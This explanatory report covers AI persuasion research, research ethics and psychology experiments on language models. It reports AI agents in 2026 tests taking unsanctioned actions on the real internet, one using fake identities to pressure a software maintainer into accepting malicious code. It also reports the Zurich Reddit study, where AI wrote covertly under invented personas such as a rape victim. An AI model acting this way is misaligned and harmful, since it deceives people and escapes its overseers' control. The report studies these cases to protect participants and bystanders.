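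| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive draft, mostly commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

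The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the difference in persuasiveness probably came from post-training. In safety testing, a developer therefore can't assume that an update is no more persuasive just because the model hasn't grown.

The most effective changes also tended to make the models less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o got 62% of its checkable claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. The combinations of model and method that the researchers expected to persuade best shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

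The falsehoods were probably a by-product. Telling one model to make up information slightly increased its false claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. A model that packs in 20 or more claims may run out of true ones.

### AI against expert persuaders

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders prepared in advance in most groups and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 in all but the first:

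| Persuader | Effect compared with a neutral chat, in points |
|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best crowdworkers from a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters lost to the AI again, even though they chose the issues and their coaching included practice against it. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

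The researchers conclude that the AI won by supplying more information. That fits the 2025 results, but the limit changed the length, speed and content of the messages all at once, so it is unclear which mattered. Testing an AI that sent short messages with no delay would help separate their effects.

Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the effect of knowing, which may matter in ordinary use. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote every reply but some participants thought a person had. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. The topics included low-stakes ones, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may defend their political views harder.

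### Ten minutes or eight weeks

Researchers measured all these effects in paid participants. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

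Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The second result is closer to the laboratory experiments than it seems, because a shift of 0.36 standard deviations is about 10 points on a 100-point scale if the ratings have a standard deviation of 28.

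Differences in exposure probably explain much of the gap. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may hardly mention economic policy in eight weeks. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The covert effect is about 1 point on the same 100-point scale, which is what three or four claims would produce at that rate. This rough calculation compares different people and issues, but it suggests that the covert chatbot may not have been unusually weak per argument.

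Consent also matters, because a person who agrees to a debate pays attention to it, whereas a covert persuader has to argue while appearing to help with something else. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with the same models in ordinary informational conversations. The models told to argue were clearly persuasive. The ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

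The effects of earlier covert arguments also had time to fade, while the open conversation came at the end. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month, and in those from 2026, 14% remained after five to ten months. If the effect had kept fading at the first month's rate, almost none would have been left by then, so probably most of the fading happens early and a small part of the effect lasts. Measuring both of Velez's groups again some months later would give a fairer comparison.

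The size of the effect can also depend on the issue. e-mc2.gr's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* puts the effect of leading models at roughly 10 points for policies and several points less for candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. People usually know more about a presidential candidate than about one economic policy, so a few new facts may change their view of the candidate less.

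### Forecasting the effect on a population

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory studies measure the second and largely guarantee the first. A simple forecast needs both, and the rate of decay:

average change in the population = share who take part × effect on those people × share of the effect that lasts

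*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions an American campaign in which 1.7% of the voters targeted replied to its chatbot's texts. If everyone who replied moved by 10 points, the average shift across all the targeted voters would be 0.17 points. If 14% of that shift lasted, the average would be about 0.02 points. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people in one case were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

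The people who reply may also be unusually easy or hard to persuade, so a researcher shouldn't simply assume that the 10 points measured in paid volunteers applies to them. A better experiment would randomise who is invited rather than who has the conversation, then survey everyone invited, including those who ignored the invitation. It would need about 157,000 people per group to detect an average effect of 0.17 points with 80% power, assuming a standard deviation of 17 points after adjusting for people's first answers.

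Tadepalli argues that elections already show that AI persuasion is weak. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is decent evidence against a very large effect, but results from advertisements may not apply to conversations, and a shift of a few tenths of a point would be too small to detect in an election result.

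Small effects can still matter if enough people receive them. If half of a country used an assistant with a hidden slant, and each user moved by Velez's 1 point, national opinion would move by half a point, which could decide a close referendum. Researchers do not know whether repeated exposure adds up over years, or how far rival persuaders would cancel the effect. Cost also matters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen's team that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Even at the lower price, reaching people would still be a significant problem.

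Covert field experiments would fill some of these gaps, but they can wrong their participants, as the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit did.

### Scoring persuasion and truth separately

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, which a study of corrections alone can't show. The researchers recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, so their beliefs could move in either direction, and had AI models argue for or against it.

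Such a design gives two scores. Let T be the number of points by which the AI moves people towards the truth when it argues for the truth, and F the number by which it moves them away when it argues against it:

persuasive power = (T + F) / 2

truth advantage = T − F

An AI with T = 12 and F = 11 has a power of 11.5 and a truth advantage of 1. One with T = 9 and F = 2 has a power of 5.5 and a truth advantage of 7. The first is more persuasive, but it leaves people better informed on average only if it argues for the truth at least 48% of the time. For the second, the threshold is 18%.

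Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that models that were free to lie were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for falsehoods. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative. But telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people, and a later correction could reverse the harm. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

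The accuracy instruction probably works better here than it would in a policy debate, because few true facts support a false theory. A model arguing about taxes can find plenty of true facts for either side, and it can mislead by citing only the ones that help its case. Checking each claim for accuracy wouldn't detect this.

Researchers can't rely on participants to notice false claims either. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

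For human feedback, the truth advantage matters more than total persuasive power, because a judge is useful only if good arguments can change their mind. By a similar calculation, the AI consultants in the study by Rahman's team had a truth advantage of 24 percentage points. Questions of value may have no agreed truth to score answers against, so a study can report only how far people moved, whether the claims that moved them were accurate, and whether important facts supporting the other side were left out.

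## Protecting participants and bystanders

In the United States, a university researcher who wants to run a persuasion experiment usually needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee of at least five people, including one from outside the institution.

### What ethics review asks for

IRBs apply the Common Rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). They weigh the risks to participants against the benefits and the value of the knowledge the study may produce, and check that researchers will protect participants' data and get their informed consent. Researchers must tell participants what the study is for, how long it lasts, what they will be asked to do, what the foreseeable risks are, how far their records will stay confidential, and that they can leave without penalty.

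An IRB can waive consent, but only if it finds that:

1. The study carries no more than *minimal risk*, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine tests.
2. The team could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. If the study uses data that identify people, it could not practicably use anonymous data instead.
4. The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
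5. The team will tell participants more afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Brief and harmless experiments on adults can be exempt from most of these requirements. If they involve deception, the exemption applies only when participants have agreed in advance to be misled.

Psychologists also have a professional ethics code from the American Psychological Association. Under Standard 8.07, they may deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception, a step called *debriefing*, by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

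### Where the rules stop

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. An AI company might give a random half of its users a more flattering chatbot for a month and measure how their opinions change. If the company pays for this itself, the Common Rule generally doesn't require it to get the users' consent or an ethics board's approval. The company could also argue that the test isn't research, because the Common Rule defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a product test may be meant only to help the company choose which version to release. State law can be stricter. Maryland, for example, applies the federal rules to all research on people there. The APA's ethics code binds its members whoever employs them, but many of the people who run product tests are engineers, whom the code doesn't cover.

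Public data are another gap, because the Common Rule exempts research on publicly available information even when it identifies people. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review of studies using Reddit data, which found that only 13.9% mentioned anything like an ethics board. It also describes a team that had ethical approval but retracted its paper after complaints from the community it had studied.

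### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

The researchers started with 34 accounts. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks. The team continued with the other 13. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments.

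Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that, for each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, an AI judge picked the winner, and the account posted it after a random delay. Some replies also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* includes the instructions to that model, which falsely stated that the users had consented and told it not to "worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

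The AI also wrote as invented people. *META*, the CMV Mod Team's (2025) announcement to the forum, listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. Another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, and it labelled 43% of them as claiming an identity or personal experience.

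The university's ethics committee had reviewed the study in 2024 as one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI, so the researchers couldn't comply with its rules and run the study as planned, but the committee's opinions aren't legally binding. According to the moderators, the committee had authorised arguments about values, and the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it. Under the Common Rule, an IRB could have refused the study, and the team would have needed approval before switching.

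The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. (Jaidka and Ahmed write in places that protests halted it, which doesn't fit their own timeline.) The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told users on 26 April. The moderators asked for an apology, a review of the approval process and a promise that the results would stay unpublished.

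The university formally warned the lead researcher and said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. But it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

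The researchers first refused to withhold their results but later agreed to, according to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025). Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. In their draft, the AI was three to six times as successful as people at changing minds, but nobody can now assess that figure properly.

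### The defence and the answer to it

The researchers argued that people who know they are in a study don't behave as they would towards a hidden manipulator, so a realistic test had to be secret. They said that the forum's users ask to hear opposing arguments, that a team member had checked every comment for harm, and that 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible among about 7,000.

Their point about realism is partly right, because people who have agreed to take part in a study pay more attention than people scrolling through a forum. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, accepts that high social value can sometimes justify deception.

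But the team didn't need to invent rape victims to answer its question. The false identities harmed people and also made the results harder to interpret, since a comment may have changed someone's mind because of the supposed experience rather than the argument. The team could have told the models to make no claims about themselves. It could also have asked the moderators for permission. They say they would have refused, but a likely refusal doesn't make asking impracticable.

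The check for harmful comments didn't address the deception. One moderator told Ho he felt violated. He had joined because he thought of the forum as a safe place to talk to other people. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that the forum could lose its purpose if members no longer believed they were talking to people (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

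In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would have required the moderators' permission, as for a study in a school, and a debriefing that let people withdraw their data. She says the AI's trauma therapist persona probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admits she might not have foreseen it. An ethics committee needs to see the model's instructions and a sample of its replies, because a plan that says only "an AI will write the replies" doesn't give it enough information.

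### What Facebook's experiment should have taught

For one week in 2012, Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts people saw, to find out whether this affected what they wrote. It had a slight effect. The results caused an uproar when they were published in the journal *PNAS* in 2014.

| | Facebook | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw | Real posts, with some left out | AI-written replies from invented people |
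| Scale | About 689,000 users | About 1,500 discussions |
| Platform's permission | Facebook ran it | None |
| Claimed justification | Its data use policy | Importance, and the need for secrecy |
| How people found out | A journal article two years later | The moderators, weeks after it ended |

*PNAS* later published an expression of concern, which noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* judges the Zurich study worse than Facebook's because its manipulation was more personal, more political and against the platform's rules.

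The Zurich team planned to disclose its experiment, which was an improvement on Facebook's. But the Facebook experiment should have made it clear that using a website isn't consent to an experiment, and that people who learn of one later will object even if the measured effect is tiny. The team also had a committee's advice in advance and went ahead without following it.

### Studying the same question with consent

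A team can avoid contact with forum users. The moderators of r/changemyview say OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. Researchers can have an AI answer old posts and pay people to compare its replies with human ones. This shows which replies readers find persuasive, but not whether those replies would have changed the original poster's mind.

Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent from everyone they recruited for live conversations, but didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned at the end who had been persuading them. They also got the correct answers to all the quiz questions except the forecasts, whose outcomes weren't yet known. A team in that position should send participants the remaining answers once it has them.

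To test covert persuasion, researchers can ask people to agree in advance to be misled. Velez's team ran its eight-week covert test on recruited participants. A forum could also invite members to join a study in which an AI will write some of the replies they see over the next three months, without telling them which ones. The AI would post only in discussions among volunteers. This design misses the reactions of people who suspect nothing and of those who would never volunteer. Researchers can estimate part of what they miss by reminding a random half of the volunteers about the AI shortly before it posts. If the reminder makes the AI much less persuasive, the effect on unsuspecting people is probably larger than the study's average.

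### False beliefs after the study

Costello and colleagues deliberately had AI argue for conspiracy theories, so their debriefing had to correct false claims as well as explain the experiment. The consent form had warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. Afterwards, participants whose AI had argued for a theory read that it might have made things up, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a second AI, which had access to the whole earlier conversation and rebutted each false claim.

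In the first experiment, the conversation raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100. The debriefing lowered it by 19.2, leaving people slightly more sceptical than when they started. This is good evidence that a correction can work, but the team measured belief when participants had just heard the opposite case and could easily guess which answer the researchers wanted. The first conversation had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories, which the debriefing didn't directly address.

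People can also leave a study with false evidence for a true conclusion. When the AI argued against the theories in that experiment, about 12% of its relevant claims were false. Only the people who had heard arguments for a theory got the correction, though both groups got it in a later experiment.

A change in someone's values is harder to undo than a false belief, because there may be no false claim to correct. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot posed as a neutral coach while following instructions to push people's moral ratings up or down. After a study like this, researchers can at least tell participants which way the chatbot was pushing and let them reconsider.

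### Dependence, disturbing content and chat logs

Participants can grow attached to a chatbot during a study that lasts weeks. In a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI published in 2025, the participants who used a chatbot most also reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. The trial didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so lonely people may just have used it more. Either way, some heavy users could be upset when the study ends and they lose access. The team should ask about dependence during the study as well as at the end, tell participants the end date in advance, and reduce access gradually for anyone who is struggling.

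Raters who label harmful output may be distressed by what they read. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had read graphic descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI build a filter, and one described recurring visions. The Common Rule may not protect such workers, because it defines a human subject as someone *about whom* a researcher obtains information, and a rater provides information about the text. The same person could become a subject if the team studied how accurately they rate, and it makes little sense for protection to depend on this. Raters should see a specific warning, be able to skip items without losing pay, and have a daily limit on the worst material.

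Chat logs often contain names, diagnoses or an employer's secrets, including details about people who never joined the study. European data protection law gives extra protection to information about health, ethnic origin and political opinions. Deleting usernames isn't enough, because a language model can guess personal details from someone's writing, as one did for the Zurich team. Publishing transcripts helps others check a study, so the consent form should ask for permission to publish them, and someone should read them before release. Researchers also need to know whether the company that supplies the model keeps the conversations or trains on them.

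### People nobody recruited

An AI agent can affect people outside a study even when the study has no participants. In 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to the institute's statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. In the worst case, Pinsent Masons reports, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI knew of no resulting harm.

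Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents in tests run by an outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In October 2026 the company disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

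The Common Rule doesn't usually apply to a British institute or a company spending its own money, and it fits these cases badly even when used only as a standard. The testers wanted information about a model, so the maintainer probably wasn't a "human subject". The rules require a new review when researchers decide to add people to a project that had none, but nobody decided to add the maintainer. They also require prompt reports of unexpected risks to "subjects or others", which could include bystanders, but only for research that an IRB already oversees.

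Useful reviewers would have asked whom the agent could reach if the barriers failed. They would have required an alarm for outgoing traffic, a person with the authority to stop the run, and a check by someone other than the test's builders that the network was closed. Instructions to the model are no substitute for these safeguards. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that when it replayed its scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks.

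To test whether an agent will pressure people, researchers can recruit adults to play the targets. They can also choose measurements that don't expose people outside the study. Costello's team had participants write mock social media posts instead of publishing real ones, so that nobody else read the false claims.

### Checklist

1. Has a committee independent of the team reviewed the plan, even if no law requires it, and can it refuse?
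2. Has the committee seen the AI's instructions, samples of its output and a list of identities it may not claim?
3. Have participants consented, including to any deception? If not, does the study meet all five conditions for a waiver?
4. Have the people responsible for the forum, school or workplace agreed?
5. Will everyone get a debriefing, including people who drop out, and has the team tested whether its effect lasts?
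6. Can participants withdraw their data once they know the truth?
7. Can raters skip disturbing material without losing pay?
8. In a long study, who looks for signs of dependence, and what happens when access ends?
9. Who can read the chat logs, for how long, and could anyone work out who wrote them?
10. Whom could the AI contact by mistake, who has tested the barriers, and who will tell the people affected?
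11. Which events stop the study, and do changes to the plan go back to the committee first?

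## Running cognitive psychology experiments on language models

Researchers can run a psychology experiment on a language model in an afternoon, without recruiting or paying participants. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored questions, measures how often a model is right. An experiment can also give evidence about how the model decides, because the researcher changes one thing at a time and compares the answers.

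In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) had GPT-3 play a game with two slot machines. They fixed the first four plays, then gave the model either one free play or six. Trying the less familiar machine can be worthwhile with six plays left, because the player can use what they learn in later plays, but with one left there are no later plays. People explore the less familiar machine for this reason. GPT-3 won more than people did but showed no sign of exploring this way, which a benchmark would have missed because it would have recorded only the winnings.

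Binz and Schulz also gave GPT-3 twelve classic puzzles. It got six right and made typically human mistakes on the other six. Binz and Schulz didn't conclude from this that it could pass for a human participant, since it might have seen the puzzles in training. Small changes to the puzzles also led it to give answers that a person would be unlikely to give. In one puzzle, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. It also correctly chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, but chose wrongly when the cards were reordered.

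*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gave this kind of research its name. It noted that many human-like biases had largely disappeared from newer models, either because the models reasoned better or because they had seen the puzzles in training. Many current models also work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-3's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to today's models, but altering a puzzle and comparing the answers is still a useful method.

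### Adapting an experiment

Suppose a team uses a model to mark essays out of 100 and wants to know whether an irrelevant number pulls its marks up or down. (In people, psychologists call this *anchoring*.) The team could proceed as follows:

1. State what the model should do if the hypothesis is true, and what it should do otherwise. If the model anchors, an essay with "page 90" in the header should get a higher mark than the same essay with "page 20". If it doesn't, the marks should be the same.
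2. Write new items. The published anchoring questions are probably in the training data, along with explanations of the correct answers, so the team needs new essays and a new source for the number.
3. Add control versions that look similar but call for a different response. The header could give 90 as the mark of an experienced examiner, in which case raising the mark is reasonable. A model that reacts equally to both headers is ignoring what the number means.
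4. Vary the wording and order. The team should write several versions of the instructions and put the number sometimes before the essay and sometimes after it. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that models can give too much weight to whatever comes last in a prompt.
5. Fix the exact model version and its settings. These include the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and on newer models the amount of reasoning.
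6. Decide what counts as one observation. Here it is an essay, so the team averages repeated marks for the same essay before comparing conditions.

Older advice was to set the temperature to 0 to make answers repeatable. This isn't always possible now, since OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 for GPT-5. A team using such a model has to run each prompt several times.

### Spotting contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Researchers can look for it by comparing a model's scores on published items with its scores on new ones. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) did this for several tests of social understanding in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, and gave both sets of items to people as well. On a test about hints, Meta's LLaMA2-70B did better on the new items, but people did too, so the new items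 were probably easier. Without human scores, a model's lower score on new items that happened to be harder could be mistaken for evidence of contamination.

Equal scores don't rule out contamination, because a model may have learned the plot of a famous test and recognise it under new names. The control versions in step 3 are a better check, because in them following the familiar plot gives the wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes of wording that greatly changed the meaning. The models' answers diverged from people's, even for a model trained on human responses.

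New items are no longer new once someone publishes them, so a team that plans to test later models should keep some unpublished or write a program that generates fresh ones.

### Why 1,000 answers are not 1,000 participants

A thousand answers from one model come from the same network and differ only because the model chooses words with some randomness, whereas a thousand people differ in age, upbringing, knowledge and mood. The closest human equivalent would be to ask one person the same question a thousand times and erase their memory after each answer.

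Suppose a model always passes eight of ten test stories and always fails the other two. After 100 runs of each story, the team has 1,000 answers, of which 80% are right. If it treats them as independent, the 95% interval is 77.5% to 82.5%. But it has tried only ten stories, and with each story as one observation the interval is about 44% to 97%. What the team needs to sample depends on its claim:

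| Claim | What to sample |
|---|---|
| This model answers this question consistently | Repeated runs |
| This model can do tasks of this kind | Newly written items |
| Language models generally behave this way | Models from different developers |

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,099 "agents", which were repeated runs of four models. The runs of each model were so alike that the researchers thought they could interpret one analysis, which related individual differences in strategy to behaviour, only for people.

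Repeated runs also inflate standardised effect sizes, which divide the difference between two conditions by the spread of scores within them. In human research, 0.8 counts as large. When Sohail and colleagues told a DeepSeek model playing a game to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own, its average winnings rose from 18.0 to 25.1, an effect size of 5.3. The 39% rise is substantial, but the effect size is this large mostly because the scores varied so little. Lowering the temperature can reduce the spread further, so the researcher partly controls the effect size.

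A claim about language models in general should be tested on many models. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models wrote favourably about the in-group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did. Testing one popular chatbot would have missed this difference. The 77 models are still not 77 independent observations, since many share training data or descend from the same base model.

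### Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. The usual test is a story about someone with a false belief. For example, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The participant knows the bag holds popcorn but, to pass, must say that Sam expects chocolate.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 got 93% of such questions right, about the level of a nine-year-old (*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, 2026). For the published version, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as six-year-olds (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The newer model matched younger children, presumably because the test was harder, so a child's age is a poor unit for comparing models across studies.

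Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details that reverse the correct answer. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed the bag held chocolate when the bag was transparent, and 98% when Sam couldn't read the label. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket.

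Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a program answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, nobody would say it is 99% of the way to multiplying, because it has probably memorised the easy ones. The comparison is fair, but the cause of a failure is harder to find in a story than in arithmetic. For example, GPT-3.5 may have failed to infer that people can see through a transparent bag, rather than failed to reason about beliefs. Ullman also found that an accidental double space in one prompt changed the model's preferred answer, so testing a single wording isn't enough.

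*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had selected two of the 40 tasks and written eight new scenarios for them. Strachan and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested this kind of alteration on 757 people. The GPT models failed as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Ullman's assumption that the changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind was therefore at least partly wrong. A team that writes altered versions should test them on people before using them to judge a model.

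Strachan and colleagues' main experiment tested several kinds of social understanding, with about 50 people per test. GPT-4 matched or beat people on four of the five tests and did worse on recognising a *faux pas*. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. Participants are asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every question right, so it could make the inference even though it had avoided giving a definite answer before.

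LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. It scored higher than people on the original faux pas questions, but the right answer to the key question was always that the speaker didn't know. A model that always gave this answer would get full marks, and follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2-70B was biased towards it. Adding stories in which the speaker did know would have revealed the bias.

Later models do better, even on harder tests. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote questions about nested beliefs, such as what I think you believe she knows. GPT-4 did better than adults on questions with six levels. But Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, found that GPT-4o could approximate human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions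 of people's actions were also often inconsistent with the mental states it inferred for them.

Sohail and colleagues went beyond stories and tested GPT-5 in games where it had to outguess an opponent. One was a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents, which reasoned to different depths about the player. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It did better against the deeper reasoners, whereas people did worse. In a second game, an employee decides whether to work while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did.

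GPT-5 has since had successors, so there is no longer serious doubt that models can perform well on theory-of-mind tasks. It is still uncertain whether a model applies one consistent account of other people's minds across different tasks. Muchovej's method tests this more directly than another set of stories would, and is worth repeating on newer models.

### Implicit associations

Developers train models not to express prejudice, so asking about it directly may reveal little. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, and many use the *Implicit Association Test*. It compares how quickly people sort words when, for example, "Black" shares a key with pleasant words and when it shares one with unpleasant words. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the test for eight models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. They gave each model a list of words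 and two names or groups, and told it to assign each word to one of the two.

bias = share of A's words that fit the stereotype of A + share of B's words that fit the stereotype of B − 1

In one reply, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them arts or humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where zero means no association. In another reply, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1. Yet on a standard benchmark of direct questions, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that it lacked the information.

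Bai and colleagues found such bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Their significance test treated 33,600 prompts as separate observations, or about 200 for each combination of model and stereotype. If answers within a combination correlate at only 0.1, the prompts carry about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. The average bias would still be far too large to attribute to chance, but its consistency across stereotypes and models is better evidence than the huge test statistic.

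The models also made biased decisions. When asked to recommend one job to each of two candidates, GPT-4 was more likely to suggest the executive post for the white candidate and the secretarial post for the Black one. Scores on the word test predicted such decisions better than an older measure based on a model's numerical representations of words. However, the word test and the decision task both make the model divide two things between two groups, so part of the correlation may come from the shared format. A stronger check would use realistic job applications, including some that the model assesses one at a time.

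The word test records the model's choices but not how fast it makes them, so it is not a true machine version of the human test. Researchers also disagree about what the human test measures. A team can avoid both problems by reporting the result as a pattern in how the model assigns words. That pattern can change with the model's settings. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering can reduce implicit social bias.

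### Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

People who write an essay against their own opinion sometimes move towards the view they argued for, especially if they feel they chose to write it. A common explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. They told it to ignore the essay and give its true view. It still rated Putin higher after a favourable essay, and lower after a critical one, than it did after an essay on an unrelated topic.

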